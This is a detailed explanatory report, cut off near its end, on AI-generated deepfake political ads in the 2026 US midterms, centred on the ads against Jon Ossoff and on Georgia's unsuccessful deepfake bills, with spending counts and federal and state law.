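# AI-edited political ads in Georgia, New York and North Carolina, 2026

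## What an AI-edited political ad is, and which rules apply to it

An AI-edited political ad is one in which generative AI made or altered at least some of the pictures, video or sound. American campaigns first spent heavily on such ads before the November 2026 midterm elections, and some showed a real opponent in a scene that never took place. In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, ran ads showing Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, getting beauty treatments. In New York, the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, released an ad showing Governor Kathy Hochul at an upscale dinner and then outside a police precinct, where a man asks, "Want some crack?" In North Carolina, the Republican state senator Michael Lee ran an AI-edited ad against an opponent, Jessica Bichler.

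*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), a survey for the news site Axios, includes the Georgia and New York ads alongside others from Michigan, Pennsylvania, Texas and Kentucky. Attack ads distorted opponents long before generative AI. An editor could pick an unflattering photograph, darken it, slow footage down or cut a sentence off halfway, but each of these tricks starts from a camera or microphone recording. Generative AI produces new pictures, video and sound from a written description, so the ad-maker no longer needs the recording.

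### Scenery, deepfakes and invented words

An ad can use AI without misleading anyone about a person. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) mentions one harmless use, generated footage of a handshake in place of a stock clip. No viewer will mistake another Blakeman ad for a recording, because it shows an AI-made Tooth Fairy who cannot find the cash to pay children in "Kathy Hochul's New York".

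A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, image or audio of a real person doing or saying something they did not. The ads against Ossoff and Hochul contain deepfakes, as does an ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, from the super PAC Front Line Action. A super PAC is an outside group, meaning an organization other than the candidate's campaign that pays for election ads, and it may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. Solender describes two scenes in the ad against El-Sayed. One is a fake family photo in which he poses with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. The other is a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Viewers can draw conclusions about El-Sayed's friends and opinions from either scene, even if he does not speak.

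Front Line Action defended the ad by saying it was based on El-Sayed's public statements and documented reporting about people around the campaign. On that view, the picture illustrates a claim, as a newspaper cartoon does, and critics should argue with the claim. The weak point in this defense is that a photorealistic family photo, unlike a cartoon, looks like evidence.

Some ad-makers go further and write words for the opponent to say. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, ran an ad in which an AI-made Governor Josh Shapiro boasts that he fast-tracked data centers after receiving $5 million in political contributions. The fake Shapiro also delivers the disclosure, saying at the start of his speech that AI created the ad.

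James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was the target of several such ads, which differ in how much their makers invented. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, in which Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children, with lyrics written by the ad's makers. The Express Tribune (2026) reported on another, from the Senate campaign arm of the Republican Party. It shows a fake performance in which a computer-altered Talarico looks into the camera and recites social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years ago.

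The campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, made an ad that is harder to classify. It shows Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, treats the lines as real remarks by Talarico placed in an unbelievable setting. Rogelberg calls the speech a fabricated monologue. They can both be right if the ideas came from Talarico and the ad-makers wrote the mock-biblical wording. Talarico said, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

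A deepfake therefore doesn't always contain a false claim, and an ad can be false even if all its footage is genuine. The recited posts, for example, are real words in fake footage. It helps to check both whether the scene in an ad happened and whether the accusation behind it is accurate.

### How an ad-maker produces the clip

The maker starts with reference photos of the opponent, which are easy to find because news photographers and the opponent's own campaign have usually published hundreds. The maker then writes a prompt, a text description of the scene that covers who is in it, what they wear and do, the lighting and the camera movement.

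An image or video model takes the photos and the prompt as input. Most of these models work by diffusion. The model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, each of which shifts the picture toward something that fits both the description and the reference face. A video model does this across a series of frames so that the face and the room stay the same throughout. Many makers first generate a still image and check the likeness before using a model to animate it. Some attempts have errors, such as a hand that merges with a cup or a face that gradually becomes someone else's, so makers generate several versions and keep the best.

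To make the opponent speak, the ad's maker can clone the opponent's voice or have an actor imitate it. A voice-cloning model can learn the pitch, timbre and rhythm of a person's speech from recordings and then read any script in that voice. In either case, software then matches the opponent's lip movements to the audio. Many ads instead leave the opponent silent and use a narrator. Finally, an editor combines the generated clips with real footage, headlines, captions and music, and adds any notices the law requires.

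The process is cheap mainly because there is no crew, location or look-alike to hire, and changing the script takes another prompt instead of another day of filming. *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) describes the results as "cheaper, stranger, and harder for voters to spot". Speed also matters. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that ad-makers work to election deadlines and that the tools have become easier to use and more precise since 2024. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent the year before. Most of that use is for tasks other than making deepfakes, such as drafting scripts and fundraising emails, analyzing data and producing voiceovers.

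### How many ads, and how much money

The most careful public count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks US political advertising. Its researchers find AI-edited ads by following news reports about them, searching for ads that carry an AI disclosure (a written or spoken notice that AI made or altered the ad), and looking for AI visuals as they view ads for their regular tracking. The spending figures come from AdImpact, a company that estimates what sponsors pay to run each ad on television, streaming services and websites. The totals measure spending on distribution, so a clip that cost very little to make can account for millions of dollars.

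The count is a minimum. Michael Franz, one of the group's directors, said the team can catch an obvious deepfake, such as an ad from Maine in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. But the team misses some less obvious uses. If a sponsor generates a background street scene with AI and doesn't disclose it, the researchers have little to search for.

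By late May the group had found 33 ads, 20 of them new since the beginning of April, and at least $19.7 million in spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) lists 164 ads and just under $80 million through September 4. Greenwood reports the group's figures through October 11 as 220 ads in 34 states and $137 million; the total also appears at the top of the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). For the whole 2024 cycle, the group had found less than $50,000 in spending. The averages in the table are spending divided by the number of ads.

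| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Average per ad | Republican share of ads | Share of ads with AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 | 70% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | just under $488,000 | 80% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | $623,000 | 81% | 27% |
| After the election | no figure | $187 million | no figure | 90% | no figure |

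The total rose by about $57 million in the five weeks to October 11, nearly as much as in the three months before. Some of that growth may reflect better detection, because the group keeps adding ads as it identifies them. One heavily aired Senate ad can outweigh dozens of clips a campaign posted online, so the $623,000 average is a poor guide to what a typical sponsor spent.

The figure of $187 million is less certain than the others. Deck (2026) reported it on November 12 in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, crediting the fact-checking organization Poynter but not naming the researchers who did the counting. Wesleyan is probably the source, because Deck says the sum is more than 3,000 times the spending of 2024, which fits Wesleyan's figure of under $50,000 for that cycle. But in late November, the Wesleyan Media Project's list of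 releases, *2026 Elections* (2026), showed nothing later than October 30. Until the group publishes a final release, $137 million through October 11 is the more reliable total, and 81 percent is a more reliable figure for the party split than the later 90 percent.

By either figure, Republicans sponsored most of the ads. In the October count, Republican sponsors paid for 81 percent of the ads and accounted for 88 percent of the spending, while Democrats paid for 12 percent of the ads. Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans view the technology more favorably, and that Republican campaigns therefore have less reason to fear a backlash from their own voters. In the consultants' survey, more Republicans than Democrats also reported using AI daily. Democrats may still use AI in ways the researchers cannot see.

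As the count of ads grew, the share that told viewers about the AI fell from 48 percent in May to 27 percent in October. Part of the fall probably comes from the method. In May the group had barely begun watching ads itself and relied on news reports and on searches for disclosures, which naturally turn up ads that have one. As its staff watched more ads, they found more without a disclosure. For the same reason, the true share without one is likely higher than the published 73 percent. In September, ads without a disclosure made up 69 percent of the ads and 78 percent of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with roughly $350,000 for ads with one.

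An ad that counts as disclosed may still not tell viewers much. The notice in Paxton's ad appears 20 seconds in, after viewers have watched most of the scene, and the Republican ad with the recited posts has "AI-generated" in small type in a corner. Front Line Action's ad against El-Sayed, by contrast, has both a written and a spoken notice.

In October, AdImpact put all ad spending for the 2026 elections at more than $10 billion, Dale Leal reported. The AI-edited ads known by then made up a small share of that, less than 1.4 percent. This share covers every ad with detectable AI, including the Tooth Fairy ads. Spending on deepfakes of opponents is smaller, but the published totals do not list it separately.

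### What federal law requires

No federal law deals specifically with AI-edited political ads, according to both Solender and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide by the law firm Wiley. Older rules about political advertising still apply, and two of them matter for the 2026 cases.

One rule requires a sponsor statement, the "paid for by" notice. In races for Congress and the presidency, federal law requires a campaign to state in its ads that it paid for them, and candidates must say in their television and radio ads that they approve the message. An outside group must give its name and say that no candidate authorized the ad. State law sets the equivalent rules for state races. Viewers can learn from the sponsor statement who paid for an ad but not how it was made, so an ad made entirely of deepfakes can fully comply.

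The other is the no-censorship rule, in section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. When a candidate for any public office buys time for an ad that includes the candidate's own voice or picture, the broadcaster may not alter the ad or refuse it because of its content. A station can, however, decline to sell any time for a state race. The Supreme Court held in 1959 that people whom a candidate defames on the air cannot sue the station, because the station had no power to stop it.

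The rule does not cover outside groups. A station may refuse their ads for any reason and can be sued for defamation if it runs them, so campaigns' lawyers send stations letters demanding that they pull these ads. The same difference applies to deepfakes. A station could have refused the Senate Leadership Fund's ads against Ossoff, but it would have had to run a Blakeman campaign ad that included his spoken approval, unedited, however misleading the staff thought it was. Section 315 does not cover streaming services or social media companies, which set their own terms.

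Two federal agencies have considered doing more. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. A federal statute forbids a federal candidate, or the candidate's staff and agents, to pose fraudulently as speaking or acting for another candidate or party in a damaging way. Public Citizen argued that a campaign does this when it fakes an opponent's words, and asked the FEC for a rule that said so. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation saying that the statute applies whatever technology a campaign uses and that it will judge each case on its facts. In spring 2025 the commission lost the quorum it needs to adopt rules or bring enforcement cases, and it still had no quorum at the end of that year.

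The interpretation would not apply to any of the three ads at the start of this section. An outside group, not a candidate, sponsored the Ossoff ads, and Blakeman and Lee were running for state office.

In February 2024, after New Hampshire voters received calls with a fake Joe Biden voice, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ruled that an existing law against robocalls with artificial voices covers AI-made voices. That July it proposed a disclosure rule for political ads. Broadcasters, cable systems and satellite providers would have had to ask each buyer whether an ad contained AI-made content and, if so, disclose it on air and in their public files. The rule would have covered ads from both candidates and outside groups, but not online ads, and it would not have banned any content. Brendan Carr, who voted against the proposal as a commissioner, became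 the agency's chair in January 2025. The FCC had not adopted the rule by the time the 2026 campaign was fully under way, and in September the Wesleyan Media Project noted that no federal rule required AI disclaimers.

### The patchwork of state laws

Four states prohibit certain uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require some form of disclosure, according to Solender, who cites the National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks state laws. The other 19 have neither. Other totals differ slightly. Greenwood counts 30 states that require a disclaimer, Wiley's guide counted more than 30 with some type of law in June 2026, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* used an earlier figure of at least 29 from the same association. The counts were made at different times and differ in how they classify states that ban deepfakes instead of requiring labels.

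What each law covers matters more than how many states have one. WashU Law's *Political Media* contrasts California and Minnesota. California requires political committees to state in an ad that AI generated or substantially altered it. Minnesota bans circulating a deepfake of a candidate without the candidate's consent and with intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, even if the deepfake is labeled. Many of the laws apply only for a set period before the vote, typically 60 to 120 days, so the same clip can be legal in June and illegal in October. Most cover only deepfakes in the narrow sense, so they require no notice for an AI-generated street or Tooth Fairy.

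The First Amendment also limits laws that restrict the content of ads, because it protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. A second California law prohibited knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-made election content. A federal judge blocked it on First Amendment grounds in October 2024, within weeks of its signing, and struck it down in August 2025. Disclosure rules restrict speech less, which helps explain why many more states have chosen them.

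Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork for the many ads that carry no disclosure. The states in the opening examples support their explanation. New York requires a notice on what its election law calls "materially deceptive media", but Georgia requires none, and the Senate Leadership Fund's ads against Ossoff ran without one.

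## The fabricated Ossoff statement of November 2025 and Georgia's law

On November 10, 2025, a year before the election, Representative Mike Collins's campaign posted a deepfake video of Jon Ossoff on X. Collins was one of three candidates in the Republican primary for Ossoff's seat. In the video, an AI-made Ossoff speaks to voters about the government shutdown.

### The invented words and the real vote

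After introducing himself, the fake Ossoff says, "I just voted to keep the government shut down." He says people tell him this will hurt farmers, but he wouldn't know because he has "only seen a farm on Instagram". He doubts that people on SNAP, the federal food aid program, come to his fundraisers in New York or California, "so, who cares?" He adds that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought the vote was a good idea, and "I could never say no to my boss."

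Duke (2025), in the Lead Stories fact check *Video of Senator Jon Ossoff Saying He Voted To Keep Government Shutdown*, transcribed the speech and found no record of Ossoff saying it. The makers apparently started from Ossoff's official Senate portrait, which dates from soon after the 2021 election, and added an AI-generated version of his voice. The fake Ossoff therefore wears a suit and a Senate lapel pin, as a senator might in a genuine statement to constituents.

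The video first appeared on an X account that describes itself as the official team account of the Collins campaign, and Collins's main campaign account reposted it. Duke found an AI disclosure, "This video is AI-generated," in very small letters in the lower-right corner. But on a phone, the text of the post covered the disclosure until viewers opened the video full screen and then tapped again, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution column *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025).

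The line "I just voted to keep the government shut down" is an opponent's description of a real vote by Ossoff. On November 9, the Senate voted 60 to 40 to advance a bill to end the shutdown, which had begun on October 1. Eight members of the Democratic caucus supported the bill. Ossoff and Schumer opposed it, along with most Democrats, who wanted a deal to extend health insurance subsidies that would otherwise expire at the end of the year.

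The campaign made up the rest of the statement. Ossoff's vote against a funding bill is not evidence that he has never seen a farm or doesn't care about people on food aid. It also doesn't show that he takes orders from Schumer, who voted the same way. Eight of their colleagues had just broken with Schumer, their leader, and the roll call doesn't record why Ossoff didn't.

### Whether a true vote justifies a false quotation

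Collins's campaign did not claim that Ossoff had said anything like this. A spokesman told the AJC that the campaign would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics and strategies" to get past "lopsided legacy media coverage". In a second statement, reported in the AJC's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025), the campaign said it was pleased that the ad had people talking about Ossoff and the shutdown, and promised to keep using "all methods permissible under the law".

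The newspaper had asked the leading Senate campaigns to commit to not using deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words or actions to mislead voters. Only Ossoff's campaign agreed. An Ossoff aide said candidates would need such a video only "if they didn't think they could win on their own". The campaign of Derek Dooley, another Republican in the primary, said Collins was "shooting himself in the foot", and the third Republican, Representative Buddy Carter, did not reply. AJC (2026) reported the following May that a conservative radio host, Eric Von Haessler, had called Collins a "dirtbag" on the air.

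Ossoff had warned about this kind of video at a Senate Rules Committee hearing in 2023. He said that anyone using AI could "with extreme realism falsely depict you or any one of us" making statements they never made, and that the audience could not tell the result from a real recording.

The video can be defended as a caricature of a position Ossoff really took. Comedians and campaigns have long put silly words in politicians' mouths, and a senator who boasts of knowing farms only from Instagram sounds like a joke. But the AJC's columnist first heard of the video from a friend who couldn't believe that Ossoff would say such things, and the columnist thought the lines just outlandish enough to leave its authenticity unclear. Bookman wrote in *What's real and what's not these days in Georgia politics?*, "It looks real. It sounds real." Three people's reactions don't show how many viewers the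 video fooled, but they suggest that the exaggeration wasn't a clear enough signal that the video was fake.

The first person also makes the accusation sound like a confession. Viewers can discount Collins's claim that Ossoff doesn't care about farmers as an opponent's opinion, but hearing it from Ossoff himself would be much better evidence of what he thinks. The campaign made the same accusation in its own voice in the text of the post, which said that Ossoff could never say no to "his boss or far-left donors", so it needed the deepfake only to make Ossoff seem to agree.

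A real vote therefore justifies attacking that vote, even harshly or unfairly, but not inventing a quotation that viewers may think is real. A prominent label could have made the quotation justifiable, because viewers would have known they were watching the Collins campaign's script, but the label in the corner was too small and easy to miss.

Ossoff's promise did not rule out every misleading use of an opponent's words. By June 2026 Collins was the Republican nominee, and an Ossoff ad said that Collins had "even admitted" that Donald Trump was in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Brasch (2026), in *Did Mike Collins 'admit' that Trump was in the Epstein files?*, rated the claim Mostly False because the ad used a genuine clip of Collins but left out the second part of his comment. An edit like this is easier to correct than a deepfake because anyone can play the full recording,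 while no original recording exists for the fabricated speech in the Collins video.

The federal statute on fraudulent misrepresentation covered Collins as a federal candidate, but the Federal Election Commission lacked the quorum it needed to enforce it, and the label would have made fraud harder to prove. At the state level, Georgia had no law on deepfakes in campaigns.

### Three bills that did not become law

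State Representatives Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, both Republicans who endorsed Collins in the Senate race, had been leading the effort in the Georgia House to pass a law making deceptive election deepfakes a crime.

Their first attempt was House Bill 986, in 2024. It would have punished anyone who knowingly published a deceptive deepfake of a candidate within 90 days of an election with two to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000, according to Capitol Beat's *Georgia House targets deepfakes in political ads* (2024). The AJC quoted Jones asking, "How can we have election integrity without knowing what the candidates are saying?" Nover's *Deepfake recordings make a point in Georgia* describes how Thomas tried to persuade colleagues by playing them a deepfake in which two of the bill's opponents, state senator Colton Moore and activist Mallory Staples, appeared to endorse it. The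 House passed the bill easily. A Senate committee approved a revised version, but the full Senate tabled it on March 26, 2024, LegiScan's *GA HB986* shows.

In 2025, after the Senate had passed Senate Bill 9, a House committee replaced its text with similar deepfake provisions. The original bill, the Georgia General Assembly's *Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act*, covered obscene AI-made images of children and longer sentences for people who use AI to commit crimes, but not elections. Emanuel Jones, a Democratic senator who had co-sponsored the original, told the AJC that nobody had ever raised election deepfakes with him.

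The House did the same in 2026 with Senate Bill 594, which began as a measure against impersonating others on social media. The House version kept that subject, brought back the provisions on obscene images and sentencing, and added the election provisions.

| Bill | House vote on the election provisions | What the Senate did |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 986 | 148–22, February 22, 2024 | Tabled the bill on March 26, 2024 |
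| Senate Bill 9 | 152–12, March 27, 2025 | Passed the earlier text 46–9 on March 4, 2025; rejected the House version on January 28, 2026 |
| Senate Bill 594 | 159–6, March 25, 2026 | Passed the earlier text 50–1 on March 6, 2026; held no vote on the House version |

The votes on the two Senate bills come from two pages on the bill tracker PRIA, *Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act* and, for the later bill, *Internet and E-mail Fraud; the criminal offense of digital identity fraud; establish*. The full Senate never passed a bill with the election provisions in it, so the lopsided Senate totals can be misleading.

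### What the 2025 bill would have banned and required

The House text of Senate Bill 9, published by the Georgia General Assembly, had two main parts. One would have created a crime called fraudulent election interference. It covered "materially deceptive media", meaning video, audio or a still image that appears to show a real person's speech or conduct that never occurred and that a reasonable observer would think authentic. To convict, prosecutors would have had to prove that the defendant knew the material was false, published it within 90 days of an election, intended to deceive at least one voter, and aimed to influence the result or cause confusion about how the election was run.

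The crime applied to staff and others affiliated with candidates, parties and political committees. Broadcasters, streaming services and websites that merely sold them advertising were exempt, as were satire, parody, artistic expression and journalism. A first offense was a misdemeanor. A further offense was a felony with the same penalties as in the 2024 bill, two to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The attorney general could bring a case only if the State Election Board recommended it. The person shown in a deepfake, or a candidate it harmed, could also ask a court to stop its distribution.

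The other part required disclosure, with no 90-day limit. A campaign ad with AI-generated content had to name its sponsor and each person it impersonated, and state that its makers had used AI and that the events might not have happened. In a video, the notice's text had to be at least 30 percent of the picture's height and stay on screen for at least 30 percent of the running time. Federal rules require only 4 percent of the height for the written sponsor statement in a television ad. The minimum fine was $10,000 per violation.

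If this bill had been in force in November 2025, the Collins campaign would not have committed the new crime, because it posted the video 190 days before the primary on May 19, 2026. Its lawyers could also have argued that the video was parody. The disclosure duty would have been a bigger problem, because the satire exemption applied only to the crime and the few tiny words in a corner of the video fell far short of the required notice. In the later version from the Georgia General Assembly, the 2026 bill simplified the notice to a statement that the makers had used AI, but the text still had to be 25 percent of the picture height.

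### The free-speech objection

Opponents said the state should not judge political speech. One told the House during the 2025 debate that the bill was "silencing dissent, plain and simple" and would leave Georgia like California, with "dissenters in handcuffs" (Georgia Recorder, *Georgia House passes bill to criminalize using AI-generated political ads*, 2025). Representative Charlice Byrd asked who would decide what is deceptive (Capitol Beat, *Georgia House-passed AI bill aims at political deception*).

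Thomas answered in 2024 that "fraud is not protected speech". A year later he said, "It's not deceptive if you put a label on it that it's AI-generated" (Capitol Beat, 2025). The bill did let a campaign publish any deepfake, even on the day before the election, if it included the full notice.

That answers much of the objection to the crime, which also required proof of knowledge and intent, but it is less convincing on the size of the notice. The federal judge who blocked California's law in 2024 objected partly to its required label, which would have filled the whole screen in the parody video at issue and obscured the joke. Georgia's notice would have taken up less than a third of the picture height, but the bill made no clear exception for parody, so a court might have raised the same concern.

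Some opponents thought the bill was too weak. Jasmine Clark, a Democratic representative who voted against it, told the House that a rich campaign could spend the rest of the year circulating deceptive material before the 90 days began, and asked, "How do you undo that damage?" The Collins video, which appeared about eight months later, fits her description.

### Why Georgia required no disclosure in autumn 2026

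Senate Bill 9 was still pending when the Collins video came out, because Georgia carries bills over from the first year of a two-year session to the second. The Georgia State Senate's *2026 Composite Status* (2026) shows that the Senate rejected the House version on January 28, 2026, and that by March 27 the chambers had not appointed a committee to negotiate a compromise. Senate Bill 594 then reached the Senate with about a week left in the session. The session ended on April 2 with no further vote, and BillTrack50's *GA SB594* lists the bill as dead from that date.

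Governor Brian Kemp called lawmakers back for a special session in June, but they passed only one major bill, on the QR codes printed on Georgia ballots, according to the Georgia First Amendment Foundation's *Legislative Watch 2026* (2026). In October, after an apparent deepfake of College Park's mayor circulated on social media, *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law* (Rhone, 2026) was still urging the state to extend its laws to such images.

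A Mississippi case shows how a state deepfake law can affect a Senate race. On October 23, 2026, the state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, warned Democratic Senate candidate Scott Colom's campaign that AI ads it had posted on social media appeared to violate the law. Fitch's office said it might seek a court order, and Colom agreed the same day to delete the ads (Arrington, 2026, *AG warns Colom to pull A.I. ads or face injunction*). Ossoff had no such law to invoke against the outside groups that ran the beauty-treatment ads.

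## The ads showing Ossoff in beauty treatments

The beauty-treatment ads grew out of a news story. On July 23, 2026, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported that Ossoff's campaign had paid thousands of dollars to a makeup artist. The same day, Vespa (2026) repeated the story in *Jon Ossoff Spends A LOT of Money on This Item* on Townhall, another conservative site, with the nickname "Pretty Boy". Six weeks later, the Senate Leadership Fund used both the story and the nickname in a television ad.

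### The forklift ad and the follow-up

The fund released the ad on Friday, September 4, according to *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops* (Buis, 2026). Its narrator is an actor sitting on a forklift. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution column *Ossoff makeup ads hint of Collins’ flagging foundation*, Torpy (2026) describes the narrator as "meaty-faced" and wincing at the thought of a senator in makeup. "He spends more money than any other Washington politician on hair and makeup," the narrator says of Ossoff, and adds that this includes "the ladies". He calls Ossoff a "phony" and a "pretty boy", accuses him of voting to raise taxes, and tells him to "put down the mascara and join the real world".

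The same ad contains AI-generated pictures of Ossoff having a manicure, a blow-dry and a facial. Viewers know how to interpret the man on the forklift, because campaigns have hired actors to play plain-spoken workers for decades. The salon pictures are harder to interpret because they show a real senator and look like photographs, and the fund did not label them.

A follow-up ad was out by September 15. Sam J. (2026), in *He Feels Pretty! Jon Ossoff Wanted Ad About His 'Makeup Budget' GONE*, called it a "doozy" that mocks Ossoff's vanity. Solender, who considers the ads a series of deepfakes, quotes further lines from it saying that Ossoff "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record" and "a lot to cover up". Those lines use makeup to stand for concealment and attack Ossoff's votes. The man on the forklift complains more simply that Ossoff isn't a regular guy.

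Torpy wrote that the plan was to air the commercials during college football games, on the theory that football fans don't care for men in makeup. The September 4 release fits that plan, since it fell on the first full weekend of the season. The fund also posted the first ad on several social media platforms.

Neither Torpy nor Solender says how much the series cost to run. Super PACs must report their spending against a candidate to the FEC, but the reports list payments by date, recipient and purpose, and usually don't identify the ad. For a rough comparison, One Nation, a nonprofit that Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes as allied with the Senate Leadership Fund, spent $1.7 million in less than a week on a tax ad against Ossoff in the summer of 2026. *Is this the most dishonest ad of 2026?* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) cites AdImpact for that figure and for an estimate of 78 million impressions.

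National Republican groups had pledged nearly $60 million to help Collins, but only a fraction of it had arrived by September, according to *Georgia U.S. Senate race is slipping off the GOP radar* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026).

### What the campaign paid for makeup

Ossoff's campaign did pay for makeup services. Ross (2026), in the Free Beacon story *Jon Ossoff Spends Thousands on ‘Makeup Services’*, found the payments in the reports that every federal campaign files with the FEC. The campaign had paid $2,887 since February to Stephanie Ponder, a freelance makeup artist in Atlanta, with the latest payment, $900, on June 10. It described the expense as "makeup services".

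Ponder's film credits, which Ross emphasized, include *The Notebook* and two of the *Hunger Games* films. Atlanta has a large film industry, so an experienced local makeup artist is likely to have worked on a few well-known productions. The $2,887 is a small amount for a Senate campaign, about 0.03 percent of the roughly $10 million Ossoff raised in the second quarter of 2025.

Ross compared Ossoff with two Democratic members of the House:

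| Candidate | Reported in 2026, as of July 23 | Description in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff | $2,887 | makeup services |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | $1,837.93 | campaign event hair and makeup services |
| Rashida Tlaib | $320 | hair and makeup services |

Ossoff led Ocasio-Cortez by $1,049 and would still have been ahead without the June payment. So the ranking holds for the makeup spending that federal candidates had reported that year, which is what Ross measured.

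### Whether he was Washington's top spender

The man on the forklift makes a much bigger claim. He leaves out the time period, replaces federal candidates with every "Washington politician", and adds hair, which Ossoff's filings don't mention.

Ross's ranking links to a search of the FEC's database for 2026 payments with the word "makeup" in the description. That search misses payments labeled "styling" or "grooming". It also misses makeup included in a larger bill. If a campaign hires a production company to film an ad, the company's bill may include the makeup artist's fee, and the public record will show only a payment for video production. Ossoff's campaign paid its artist directly and said what the money was for, so some of Ossoff's lead may come from more detailed bookkeeping.

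The database also leaves out people who aren't running for office. Raw Story's *MAGA Senate hopeful’s ‘desperate’ makeup stunt torched amid blistering ad war* (2026) recounts Torpy's example of Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who had a Pentagon green room turned into a makeup studio for television appearances. Officials said Hegseth applies the makeup himself. A search of campaign spending would miss the room, because no campaign paid for it, and would also miss makeup that politicians buy with their own money.

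The filings can't support a claim about all of Washington, but the fund stated one as fact. They also don't prove that someone else there spent more than Ossoff. The fund could accurately have said that Ossoff reported spending more on makeup in the first half of 2026 than any other federal candidate. That version could still have been funny, though probably less so if the actor had also mentioned the amount. He never mentions it in the narration that Torpy and Buis quote. Viewers who hear that a senator outspends everyone in Washington on hair and makeup are unlikely to guess that the amount was $2,887 over five months.

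### What the salon pictures add

An FEC filing lists the recipient, amount, date and purpose of each payment. Ossoff's filings list no manicure, facial or blow-dry. The fund made up those treatments, and they change the accusation as well as illustrate it.

Makeup is a routine cost of appearing on television. Tymeka McNeal Juniors, a makeup artist who worked at CNN for 14 years, told Torpy it was "a technical necessity", especially under high-definition lights. Ross doesn't say which events Ponder worked on, so the payments may have been for filming ads, interviews or other work. The pictures instead show Ossoff leaning back and enjoying a facial, and suggest that donors paid for it.

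That would be a more serious charge. Federal law bars candidates from spending campaign money on personal expenses, which are those they would have even if they weren't running. A campaign can easily defend makeup for a commercial but would struggle to defend a manicure. The fund never accused Ossoff of breaking this rule, and many viewers won't know it exists. But they can still feel that it's wrong for a politician to get pampered with other people's money, and only the pictures give them a reason to think Ossoff did.

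In 2007, critics mocked John Edwards, a Democrat then running for president, because his campaign had paid for two $400 haircuts. A popular online video set footage of him fixing his hair before a television interview to the song "I Feel Pretty". The joke was much like the one about Ossoff, and arguably just as petty, but the footage was real. Edwards had sat there with a comb and a hand mirror, so anyone who thought the video unfair could argue only about whether that mattered.

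The fund could have made its point without AI. The actor delivers the whole accusation, and an editor could have illustrated it with a close-up of a makeup brush, a photo of Ossoff at a podium and an image of the filing. AI added the sight of Ossoff in the chair, the one part of the ad that no record supports.

### The tax claim in the same ad

The makeup drew nearly all the attention, but the man on the forklift also says that Ossoff "voted to raise taxes by two grand, and to tax overtime too". Such taxes would matter far more to most households than the makeup.

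The line closely resembles one from the One Nation ad that Crosby and Sims checked in August, which accused Ossoff of supporting a $2,100 tax increase. Crosby and Sims rated that claim false and traced the number to Ossoff's vote against the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law. Ossoff had opposed the bill partly over its cuts to health programs.

The number has some basis, because the law extended 2017 tax cuts that would otherwise have expired at the end of 2025. Many families would have paid more if the bill had failed and Congress had passed nothing in its place. It is fair to say that Ossoff voted against a bill that prevented a tax increase, but voting against extending a tax cut, for other reasons, is different from voting to raise taxes. The overtime claim is even weaker. Overtime pay was already taxable, and the bill created a temporary deduction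 for part of it. Ossoff voted "to tax overtime" only in the sense that he voted against the bill containing that deduction.

These claims can be made without AI, and a rule about deepfakes would not cover them. Viewers who learn that the salon pictures are fake might reasonably distrust the rest of the ad, but an AI label could also lead them to conclude that only the pictures are in doubt.

### Ossoff's demand and the fund's answer

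At a virtual news conference carried by C-SPAN on the day the ad came out, a reporter asked Ossoff about the use of AI. He called it "deeply troubling" to see deepfakes in political advertising, described a "slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate", and said "the ad should come down immediately."

According to the rough transcript in Grabien's *Sen. Ossoff on AI-Generated Deepfake of Him in Campaign Ad*, Ossoff also called on Collins to condemn the ad and said that Collins had "deceptively used" deepfakes too, referring to the shutdown video of November 2025. Ossoff then raised allegations about Collins's congressional office and associates.

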